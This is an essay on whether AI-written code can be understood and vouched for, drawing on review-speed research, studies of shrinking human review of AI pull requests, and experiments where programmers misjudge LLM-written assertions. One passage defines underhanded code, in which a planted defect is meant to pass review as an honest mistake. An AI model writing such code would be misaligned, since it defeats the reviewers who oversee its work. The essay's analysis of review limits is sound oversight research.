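# Can code be precise and still opaque? Reading, testing and accepting machine-written programs

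## What it takes for code to count as white-box

Source code is the text of a computer program, written in a programming language such as Python or C that people can read. A processor can't execute this text directly. Either a compiler translates it in advance into machine code, the numeric instructions for one kind of processor, or an interpreter works through it as the program runs. In both cases, the running program takes inputs and produces outputs. Until a few years ago, people almost always wrote source code themselves, but now AI systems often write it.

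Someone who receives a machine-written program can accept it because they have read and understood it, accept it because it passed tests, or refuse it. Treating the program as a black box means judging it only by running it and comparing inputs with outputs. Code is white-box if a competent reader can use its text to predict what the program will do and vouch for it. The reader must be able to see the text, but people disagree about whether that is enough.

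### Precision, access and legibility

Code is precise in the sense that its text has one meaning, because every programming language has rules that fix what each construct does. For example, `-7 / 2` is −3 in C, which discards the fraction when it divides whole numbers, and −3.5 in Python 3. A reader who knows the language has nothing to interpret, unlike a cook reading "season to taste" in a recipe. The rules can have gaps, though, as when the C standard leaves the effect of some mistakes undefined. If a C program reads past the end of an array, what happens depends on the compiler and the machine.

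Whether people can see a program's code is separate from whether the code is precise. Companies ship most commercial software as machine code and keep the source private, and users of a web service see no code. These programs are as precise as those whose source anyone can download.

Legibility is how well a given reader can work out what a program does from its text in a given time. Unlike precision, it depends on who is reading and how long they have. People often assume they know what a program does because its code is exact and they can see it.

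Two small programs show the gap. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system that turns small trained neural networks into Python. One task was to output the sum of the last five numbers at each position in a list, and the paper prints two programs that do it. One program keeps five variables, which start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and recomputes them at every step with formulas like −b + c + 190. Its output is 483 minus the fourth variable. The other program shifts each new number through a row of five variables and outputs their sum.

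The two programs compute the same function, and they are equally precise and equally open to inspection. Anyone can trace the ugly one by hand. If the first number is x, the fourth variable becomes 483 − x and the output is x. This trace is correct, but it gives the reader almost no idea that the program is adding up the last five numbers. The team got the plain version by simplifying the network's weights, using transformations that leave its behaviour unchanged, before extracting the code.

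### Three questions about one loop

How much legibility a reviewer needs depends on what they have to answer. In rising order of difficulty:

1. What does the program do on this input?
2. Can it ever do X, where X is something like deleting a file or running forever?
3. Does it do only what was wanted?

A few lines of Python are enough to pull these apart.

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
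    else:
        n = (3 * n + 1) // 2
```

The loop takes a whole number n. If n is even, the loop halves it. If n is odd, the loop triples it, adds one and halves the result. The loop stops when n reaches 1. A beginner can learn every symbol in the code in ten minutes.

For any particular start, the reader just follows the rule. From 6 the run goes 3, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1. From 27 it takes 70 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 4,616. *Some considerations on Collatz conjecture* (Luccio, 2020) prints that whole run, but lists 1593 after 395, where the rule gives 593. A reader with a pencil can catch this error, which is a fair example of how useful it is to be able to answer question one. *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers* (Elsenhans, 2025) describes an algorithm with which a standard PC can follow single runs from starting numbers of up to ten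 billion digits.

Now let X be "run forever". The claim that the loop stops for every positive starting number is the Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937 and remains unproved. Reading the code still settles part of the question. An even start drops below itself at the first step. An odd start of the form 4k + 1 (5, 9, 13 and so on) goes to 6k + 2 and then to 3k + 1, which is smaller than the start. So for three quarters of all starting numbers, a few lines of algebra show that the run soon falls below its start, and if all smaller numbers have already been checked, the loop must stop for this one too. The remaining starts have the form 4k + 3. After two steps they reach 9k + 8, more than double the start, and whether the next step goes up or down depends on k, so the same simple algebra no longer covers every case.

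The remaining option is to check numbers. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*, says David Barina's computations have covered every starting number below 2^71, about 2.4 sextillion, and offers a method that should reach 2^77 with similar computing resources. He also judges that a proof appears out of reach with current techniques. ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted formal mathematics, lists the full conjecture as open, but it also lists a machine-checked argument, still under review, that some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. In late November, Evans (2026), in *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, still quoted the mathematician Paul Erdős's remark that "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems," even though AI systems had produced claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems that year.

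Collatz is an extreme case, and most loops in working software stop for reasons that a programmer can give in a sentence. But it rules out a tempting inference, that a reader who can follow every run of a short program must be able to say what all the runs have in common. (Nor is there a general method to fall back on, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure decides for every program whether it halts.)

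To answer the third question, the reviewer needs a specification, a statement of what the program should do, and the five lines don't contain one. The loop never ends if it starts at 0, which it halves forever, or at −1, which it keeps returning to. A reviewer can discover this by trying those values, without any number theory. It is a defect only if the program was wanted to do something else. If the person who asked for the loop meant positive numbers only, and the surrounding program guarantees them, there is no defect. But if the number comes from a web form, a visitor who types 0 can hang the server.

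Whether the loop is white-box depends on the property. For any starting value, a reader can vouch that n equals 1 if the loop stops, because the first line contains the only exit condition, but can't vouch that the loop will stop. The claim "We understand this code" is therefore incomplete until somebody adds which behaviour they would vouch for.

### Following the whole and understanding the parts

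Machine-learning researchers had a similar argument about their own models. Many assumed that linear formulas, rule lists and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests that end in an answer) are interpretable and neural networks aren't. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that the word "interpretable" covered several ideas. Two of his distinctions apply to code almost unchanged, since a decision tree is a program made of nested if-statements.

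Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

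Big rule lists and deep trees can fail both tests, for different reasons. They fail simulation when they are too large for a reader to work through. Lipton suggests that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise says that simple rules stop helping once there are very many of them. Decomposition depends on whether the parts mean something to the reader, so a tree with a million plainly labelled nodes still passes. Lipton says anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fail this test, as would an input known only as "feature 212" in a node that tests whether it exceeds 0.37.

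He also distinguishes two kinds of simulation, one that depends on the total size of the model and another that depends on the work needed for a single answer. With a full decision tree twenty levels deep, a clerk could process an application by hand in a few minutes, because each case involves only twenty questions. But the tree has 1,048,576 possible endings. Whether any of them leads to approval of a loan that the bank's policy forbids is another instance of question two, and following even a hundred applications won't settle it.

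People can measure these criteria. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people about mathematical formulas. It scored simulatability by how often respondents picked a formula's correct output in a multiple-choice question, and decomposability by whether they could tell how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. The paper notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes a simpler approach, capping the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

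The Collatz loop easily passes both of Lipton's tests, at least for modest starting numbers, because every part has a plain meaning and anyone can run it by hand. The tests show whether a reader can follow a mechanism, but someone who has to approve a program usually needs more than that.

### Asking AI systems for programs

All this matters beyond software engineering because of a family of proposals about AI. A large neural network is the standard example of a black box because it consists of billions of numbers, none with an agreed meaning. But a network can write a program, and perhaps people can inspect the program even if they can't inspect the network. They would then need to trust only the program.

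Some researchers came to white-box code while searching for better algorithms. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model to evolve programs that construct mathematical objects. In that system's successor, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite programs and an automatic score determines which versions are kept. One of the resulting programs helps schedule work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) credits this program with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment" because humans can read it. Evolved programs vary in how well they fit that description. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), most of them are themselves search procedures, so a mathematician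 who reads one learns how it looks for an answer but may find the answer as surprising as before.

Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to explain behaviour. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), they used it to write Python programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. The paper calls these programs "human-readable, mechanistic descriptions", but cautions that a program that predicts the behaviour well may not match the process that caused it, so a reader could understand the program perfectly and still be wrong about how the player makes decisions.

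Michaud and colleagues went further and tried to replace the network altogether. They trained a small recurrent network (one that reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory along), simplified it, reduced its memory to a finite set of states, and searched for the shortest formulas that reproduce the transitions between them. The method solved 32 of 62 simple tasks on lists of numbers, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, solved 30. One of the resulting programs adds binary numbers by the textbook method of carrying a digit. The team used the verification language Dafny to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those never tested. It is hard to imagine proving this from the raw weights. However, the tasks were tiny, and the method failed where the network stored information in continuous quantities instead of discrete states.

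*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for an AI system to come with a quantitative guarantee, derived from a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which describes what the system's outputs would do to the world. Language models might write that world model as a probabilistic program, one that computes with probabilities. The paper suggests that such programs may be "interpretable by default" if the language models learned from code by human programmers, or if there is pressure for the generated language to stay translatable into ordinary English and back.

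### Is code white-box by nature?

"By default" could mean that code is white-box by its nature, and there is a real case for that view. Each line of code has a documented meaning, which no single weight in a network has. Michaud and colleagues describe a trained network as fuzzy and continuous and a program as precise and discrete, and they expect the program to be "more interpretable, precise, and verifiable" for that reason. A reader can take code apart, change one line and see what happens, or run it through a proof checker. On this view, if nobody understands a piece of code, it is because nobody has studied it yet.

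On the opposing view, code is white-box only when somebody understands it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is closer to this view than the phrase "by default" suggests. It ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5, and a machine-generated model reaches level 3 only when human experts have fully audited it, so an unaudited program ranks lower however readable it looks. The paper also expresses doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

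The second position is better for anyone who has to accept or refuse a program. If exact meaning and visible text were enough, a neural network with published weights would be white-box too. Anyone can read the weights and the short program that multiplies them together, and a computer executes them by fixed rules of arithmetic. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Studying code also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Mathematicians have studied the Collatz rule for 89 years and still don't know whether every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. Most acceptance decisions also have a deadline, and a reviewer who has to sign today without understanding the program isn't helped by the fact that someone could in principle come to understand it.

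The first position is right only in that code is a much better starting point for understanding than weights are. How much this helps the reader depends on what made the code hard to read.

### Where opacity comes from

Code is sometimes opaque simply because there is too much of it to read. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Manderscheid, in *From solving to 'digesting'*, gives its length as roughly 250,000 pages. The version in Lean, a programming language in which a machine can check proofs, exceeds 17 million lines, according to topontiki.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026). Even if every line were clear, reading them all at one line a second, without sleep, would take more than six months.

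Other code is opaque because nothing in its production rewarded clarity. The program with the constants 198 and 483 is short, and nobody meant it to be confusing, but training pushed the network towards right answers, and the extracted code inherited whatever structure resulted. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is a longer example. A specialist could get through its 166 pages, and mathematicians believed it correct, yet NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complaining that "the paper is not written for humans". The proof came with a Lean version, which is precise by construction. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s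 approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, but not the one people thought they were reading.

The remaining cause is intent. Some programmers obfuscate code, making it hard to read without changing its behaviour, often to protect a trade secret or to hide malware from analysts. Readers of obfuscated code can tell that they don't understand it. Underhanded code looks clear but contains a planted defect that could pass for an honest mistake. Its author wants reviewers to believe they have understood the code and approve it.

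## How much of a program a person can read

The six-month estimate for reading the Lean version of the Riemann proof was too low, because it assumed a pace of one line a second, or 3,600 lines an hour. Software engineers have measured how fast people can read code and still find its errors, and the best-supported figure is about 200 lines an hour. At that rate, a reviewer can inspect about 1,600 lines in an eight-hour day and will have to skim or skip the rest of a longer program.

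### Lines per hour

The measurements began with formal inspections. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a process in which participants with fixed roles study the code beforehand and then meet to go through it. They sort the errors they find into categories so that the team can see where its mistakes come from. Managers could record how long this took, how many lines it covered and which defects turned up afterwards. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred inspections and later testing to relate the effort spent per thousand lines to the inspection's effectiveness. This provided a basis for recommending how many lines to inspect per hour.

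The figure of 200 lines an hour comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009), which analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process. In this training method, developers log their time and defects and review their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects they removed, even after accounting for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, they found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

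That is a lower standard than understanding the program. Developers who kept to the recommended pace still missed a large share of the defects in their code, even though they had written it themselves. Someone reading a machine-written program starts without an author's knowledge of what each part is for.

Companies that sell review tools publish looser limits. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* allows up to 500 lines an hour and recommends 200 lines per review, with an absolute maximum of 400. Conley, summarising what appears to be the same study, reports that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, and that they became much less effective after about an hour. Reviewers plausibly miss more when they read faster, but defects found per line is a weak measure of this when nobody knows how many defects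 the code contained. A change that renames one variable in fifty files is long, quick to read and probably clean, so a low count doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless.

Here are the reading times at 200 lines an hour and at the vendor's 500. The small voting program has 460 lines, and the 535,496 lines come from an AI-written port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to another programming language.

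| Lines | At 200 an hour | At 500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | 2.3 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 2,000 | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| 50,000 | 250 hours | 100 hours |
| 535,496 | 2,677 hours | 1,071 hours |

At the slower pace, one person would need 67 forty-hour weeks to read the last program. Even the 2,000-line program would take more than a day's work, and about ten separate sittings if attention fades after an hour.

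Organisations have inspected code on this scale. In the 1990s, a typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch added or changed about half a million lines, which could require roughly 1,500 inspections. At about 20 person-hours each, those inspections would take 30,000 person-hours. That is eleven times the figure in the table, partly because each inspection involved four or more people. But Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, say that industrial adoption of formal inspection stayed low because developers and organisations complained about the time and cost.

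*Quality Is Free* cites an early report on the Personal Software Process that suggested spending about 65% as long reviewing code as writing it. This rule of thumb made sense when a person typed every line. If an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself) writes 2,000 lines in ten minutes, a reviewer following the rule would have six and a half minutes to read them, a pace of over 18,000 lines an hour.

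### Why effort can grow faster than length

Sixty-seven people could divide the 535,496 lines among themselves and finish reading in a week. Each would know about 8,000 lines, but nobody would know whether one person's part fits another's.

A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might affect each other. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and 100 parts make 4,950. Suppose each part is 100 lines long and takes half an hour to read, and checking whether two parts interfere takes one minute. Ten parts then take five hours to read and 45 minutes to cross-check, while 100 parts take 50 hours to read and more than 82 hours to cross-check. A program ten times as long therefore needs about 23 times as much work.

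Programmers avoid most of this with interfaces, which specify how other code may use each part. If a payroll program calls a function `tax(income)`, and the interface specifies that `tax` returns the tax owed and changes nothing else, someone reading the payroll code can skip the inside of `tax`. If each of the 100 parts uses at most three others, and only through their interfaces, there are at most 300 pairs to check, and doubling the number of parts only doubles that limit.

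All of this depends on the promise being true. Suppose `tax` also switches a rounding setting that the whole program shares. The invoicing code never calls `tax`, but its totals are a cent off whenever payroll has run first. A careful reader of the invoicing code won't find the cause there, because every line is correct. Compilers for some languages enforce part of the promise. But in Python, a programmer marks a variable as private by starting its name with an underscore, and the interpreter doesn't stop other code from changing it, so the reader has to check that none does.

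The table's hours are therefore a reasonable estimate for a program with well-separated parts, but much too low for one whose parts depend heavily on each other. Likewise, if a ten-line change alters a function that forty other parts use, a person can read it in three minutes but may need an afternoon to decide whether it is safe.

### When output doubles and reviewers don't

Most reviewers today read changes to a program rather than the whole program. A developer, or an agent working for one, submits a change as a pull request, and someone else is supposed to look at it before it is merged into the program. The attention available for each pull request therefore limits how much reviewers can read.

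*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks that budget inside one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The firm paid for the tools without limits and gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study first appeared in July 2026, and a revised version followed in November.

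The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The team compared the change in each developer's output after they started with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months, and settled on an estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Some of the other statistical methods they tried gave much smaller effects. Reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever had caused them.

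The changes also got bigger. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the average developer went from changing 5,246 lines a month to 12,505, with extreme cases capped. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would need nearly 63 hours to inspect one developer's monthly output, up from 26. Some changed lines need little reading, but a colleague who also has their own code to produce doesn't have 63 hours a month for inspection.

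Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company mostly filled the gap with automated review. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if the reviewer wrote at least one comment, and the share of pull requests with such a review fell from about 39% to about 21%. Silent approvals held steady at around half of all pull requests, so there were far more of them. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

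The company's quality figures show no damage from any of this. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the team regards as essentially flat. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. Developers who had merged an AI-labelled change opened more bug fixes over the next week or two, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin. They seem to have been busier in general, and there is no sign that they were fixing problems caused by those changes.

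The company cut its substantive reviews nearly in half, relative to volume, and nothing visibly broke. He and colleagues treat their figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harms. That caution seems right, and the figures don't establish that the lost reviews had little value. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it, so a defect doesn't count until some input or condition makes it appear. The figures also don't measure how many people at the company know what the code does. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, so it can't assume that even the developer whose name is on a change has read it.

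Among pull requests that people reviewed, AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments but didn't need more rounds of revision.

This company was unusually keen on AI, but a similar pattern appears across GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from exactly one year earlier, in a sample of more than 100,000. Press summaries of the paper seem to contradict each other. MIT Sloan reports 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install), while Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

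Both pairs of figures appear in the version dated 27 May 2026, issued as NBER Working Paper 35275. The 180% is the combined effect of three generations of tools on commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they go. Those tools are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended, and together they raised releases by 30%. The 741% and the 20% describe only the agents that work alongside the developer, which also raised pull requests by 65%. In both sets of figures, the gain shrinks at nearly every step from writing code to releasing it.

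Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing and preparing releases. They fitted a simple model of production to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming in and the human effort at each step. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work, and 0.25 is close to zero. However, they describe the model as highly stylised, and they didn't measure reading time. AI tools also tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count, and the effect on releases varies from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for OpenAI's Codex. The paper supports the idea of a human bottleneck, but only the company study shows reviewers becoming the bottleneck.

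### Approved, read, understood

The best public data on how much agent-written code is reviewed before it merges is AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 agent-written pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. AI agents alone had reviewed almost 23%, which leaves about 16% where a person visibly took part in the review.

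The 84% figure includes pull requests that never merged, so it is not the share of AI code that ships without human review. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the two kinds went without visible human review at nearly the same rate, 69.9% and 69.2%. The human comments did differ. About a quarter of those on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

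*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also draws on AIDev, but it counts differently and gets a very different result. It includes only pull requests that somebody had merged or rejected, in projects with at least 500 stars. Of these 11,048 pull requests, only 1,249, or 11%, had no human comment. Bigger projects probably do check submissions more closely, but a comment also requires less than a review, since even "please rebase this" would count. Neither study reports what share of merged changes had no human review. He and colleagues come closer with their company data, where only about 21% of merged pull requests had a human review with a written comment by the end of the study, down from a peak of about 48%.

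Researchers count approvals and comments because GitHub stores them, but it doesn't store whether anybody read the code. Duma and colleagues point out that a maintainer may inspect a change and leave no trace. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), AIDev doesn't distinguish between agents that acted on their own and agents that a person had set to work, and a person who started the agent may have read every line before submitting. Timestamps can show that a reviewer had too little time to read a change carefully. Someone who approves a 61-line change a minute after opening it would have had to read at 3,660 lines an hour to finish it. But an hour between opening and approving doesn't prove that they read the change, since they may have been doing something else.

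A reviewer can read a program slowly and conscientiously and still not fully understand it. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends ninety seconds on the five-line Collatz loop, which is long enough to read every symbol and approve the loop without thinking to try 0. Review logs don't show which behaviours the reviewer could vouch for, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the reviewer.

Developers who review AI-written changes seem to feel the difference. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, asked 17 practitioners to list what makes changes across several files hard to review and to vote on which problems were dangerous. Trust got 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes. The practitioners complained that the agent gives no reasons for its choices, and that code it was sure of looks the same as code it guessed at, so they can't tell where to spend their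 attention. The researchers then designed a tool that marks the risk of each line and file, and 63% of the 43 people they surveyed expected it to reduce their effort. Those people had watched an animation and hadn't reviewed anything with it. (The team had thrown out another 54 responses because a language model appeared to have written them.)

A hurried reviewer could always approve a colleague's code without reading all of it, reasonably assuming that at least the colleague knew how it worked and could answer questions. If an agent wrote the change and the developer who submitted it only skimmed it, the approval may be the only sign that a human was involved.

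## What reviewers find and miss in ordinary code

A reviewer's approval is only as reliable as their ability to tell correct code from incorrect code. Researchers measure this ability by giving programmers code with known faults and counting how many they catch. Programmers miss many of the faults, even when the code is short, readable and apparently written in good faith.

### Judging a single line

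One proposal is for AI systems to write assertions alongside their code, so that someone who can't read a whole program can read something shorter. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that must hold when the program reaches it. If the condition fails, the program stops with an error. A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result. For a function that sorts a list, a postcondition might state that no item in the result is smaller than the one before it. A person checks that this line expresses what they want, and the computer checks the result against it every time the function runs.

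The proposal depends on people being able to tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested this on 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. The researchers used 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises that OpenAI created to evaluate language models. For each function they selected one correct and one incorrect postcondition, both written by older OpenAI models. Each participant judged ten of these assertions after seeing the function's code, which they could assume was right, and an English description of it. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error on at least one correct result.

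The participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a manager couldn't find the bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were. Time was a slightly better clue, since participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on the ones they missed. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that more experienced programmers were more accurate.

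The participants weren't just guessing, although their score of 49% is close to chance. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and only 51% of the incorrect ones, so their acceptance was some evidence that an assertion was correct. How far to trust an acceptance depends on how many assertions were wrong to begin with. Suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions and 10% are wrong. The 10% is an assumption, since the experiment used roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions.

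| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 666 | 51 | 717 |
| Rejected | 234 | 49 | 283 |

Of the 717 accepted assertions, 51 (7.1%) are wrong. The reviewers reject half of the wrong assertions but also a quarter of the right ones, so the share of wrong ones only falls from 10% to 7.1%. They reject nearly five right assertions for every wrong one. If 30% of the assertions were wrong at the start, about 23% of the accepted ones would be wrong, and if 1% were wrong at the start, about 0.7% would be. When reviewers are this accurate, a better model helps much more than a reviewer does.

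A second reviewer would help less than expected. If both had to accept an assertion and their mistakes were unrelated, 5% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong, and almost half of all correct assertions would be rejected. But their mistakes would probably be related, because nearly everyone accepted some of the same wrong assertions.

### Why a wrong assertion looks right

One of the functions, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. Kaufman and Murali print a model-written postcondition for it that amounts to this, where `ret` is the function's result:

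```
assert not ret or any(
    abs(i - j) < threshold
    for i in numbers for j in numbers
    if i != j)
```

In English, either the function returned False, or the list contains two different numbers closer together than the threshold. The last condition, `i != j`, stops the assertion from comparing a number with itself, which would give a distance of 0 and pass almost any True answer. But `i` and `j` are the numbers, not their positions, so the condition also excludes equal numbers at different positions in the list.

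For the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is True because the two numbers are 0 apart. The assertion skips this pair because the values are equal, finds no other pair, and stops the program with an error. It works on any list without repeats, such as [2.0, 2.2].

The condition should have compared positions:

```
assert not ret or any(
    abs(x - y) < threshold
    for i, x in enumerate(numbers)
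    for j, y in enumerate(numbers)
    if i != j)
```

Python's `enumerate` supplies each number with its position. The last line is the same in both versions, but `i` and `j` are positions only in this one. Programmers usually use those letters for positions, so a reader who relies on that habit will read the other version as if it were this one.

Both versions also let some wrong answers through. If the function returns False, `not ret` is true and the assertion passes without checking the list, so a function that always returned False would always pass. Kaufman and Murali treat this incompleteness as separate from incorrectness, where an assertion rejects some right answers. Participants' ratings of completeness had a weak positive correlation (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs each correct assertion could detect.

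Only 17.6% of the people who judged an incorrect assertion for `has_close_elements` caught it, though the one they saw may not have been the one above. The gap was even bigger for `common`, a function that returns the items two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion goes through the first list, keeps each value that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result, sorts the kept values, and compares them with the result. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. Because 1 appears once in that result, the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and fails, since [1] doesn't equal [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants spotted that this assertion was incorrect, while 92% recognised the correct one for the same function.

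These figures for single functions are rough, since only about 14 people judged each assertion. Participants also did not simply accept every assertion. On a function called `match_parens`, 82% caught the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one.

To find out how people reach these judgements, Kaufman and Murali asked another ten programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. A common method was to check that the assertion had a clause for each requirement in the function's description. This works well when a clause is missing. One participant noticed that an assertion lacked "the requirement that they are all integers", and 75% of the people in the main experiment had caught an incorrect assertion for the same function. The method works badly on `common`, because the incorrect assertion has a clause for every requirement. It sorts, looks in both lists, and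 contains a condition about appearing once. To see the fault, a reader has to work out what that condition does to a particular list.

One counterexample is enough to show that an assertion is incorrect, but the programmers mostly looked for one after they had become suspicious. They used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed a doubt they already had. Someone who has no doubts about `i != j` has no reason to try [2.0, 2.0], just as someone approving the Collatz loop has no reason to try 0. Running the assertion on thousands of random lists can turn up a repeated value even if nobody suspects a problem, which is one argument for testing. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements and got 7 of those 12 wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

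### Explanations that don't help

AI systems usually explain their code, and an English sentence is easier to read than a nested condition. Kaufman and Murali set out to study explanations and preregistered the prediction that comments would help. They did not expect the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, and analysed it afterwards.

They gave each assertion one of four kinds of comment, or none. An exact comment matched the assertion. An over-specified comment described the assertion as stricter than it was, and an under-specified comment left out something it required. The fourth kind both added and left out conditions. For example, the under-specified comment for the correct assertion about `common` described the result as sorted and containing shared elements, but left out that each appears only once.

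Having a comment made no significant difference to accuracy, even when the comment was exact, though participants took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none. Under-specified comments seem to have done harm. Accuracy was 54.3% with them and 62.7% with no comment, while average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The confidence effect is fairly solid, but the harm to accuracy is less certain. The difference from having no comment wasn't a formal finding. The formal comparison was between under-specified and exact comments, and its result would have come up by chance about one time in 27 if there were no real effect, in a study that ran several such comparisons.

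An exact explanation of an incorrect assertion doesn't help because it accurately describes the wrong condition. If a comment mentions "two different numbers", the reader still has to work out whether that means different values or different positions. An explanation that worked through a list with a repeated number might do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Kaufman and Murali expect their results to carry over because they were studying people, not models. That is plausible for the general pattern but not for the exact percentages. Current models presumably write fewer incorrect assertions, which would lower the 10% in the calculation above. If better models mainly stop making obvious mistakes, readers would also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The researchers left out trivial and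 very long assertions, and kept only functions for which the models had produced at least one correct and one incorrect version, so a typical batch would include some assertions that are easier to judge.

### Flaws in ordinary changes

Participants in that experiment knew which line to judge, but someone reviewing a pull request has to find it first. Security researchers have studied this search most closely, because a vulnerability (a weakness an attacker can exploit) usually has no visible effect until someone attacks it.

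*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 experiment as a sign that security reviews catch relatively little. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater readiness to report problems. The developers were paid, which makes it harder to blame the result on a lack of motivation.

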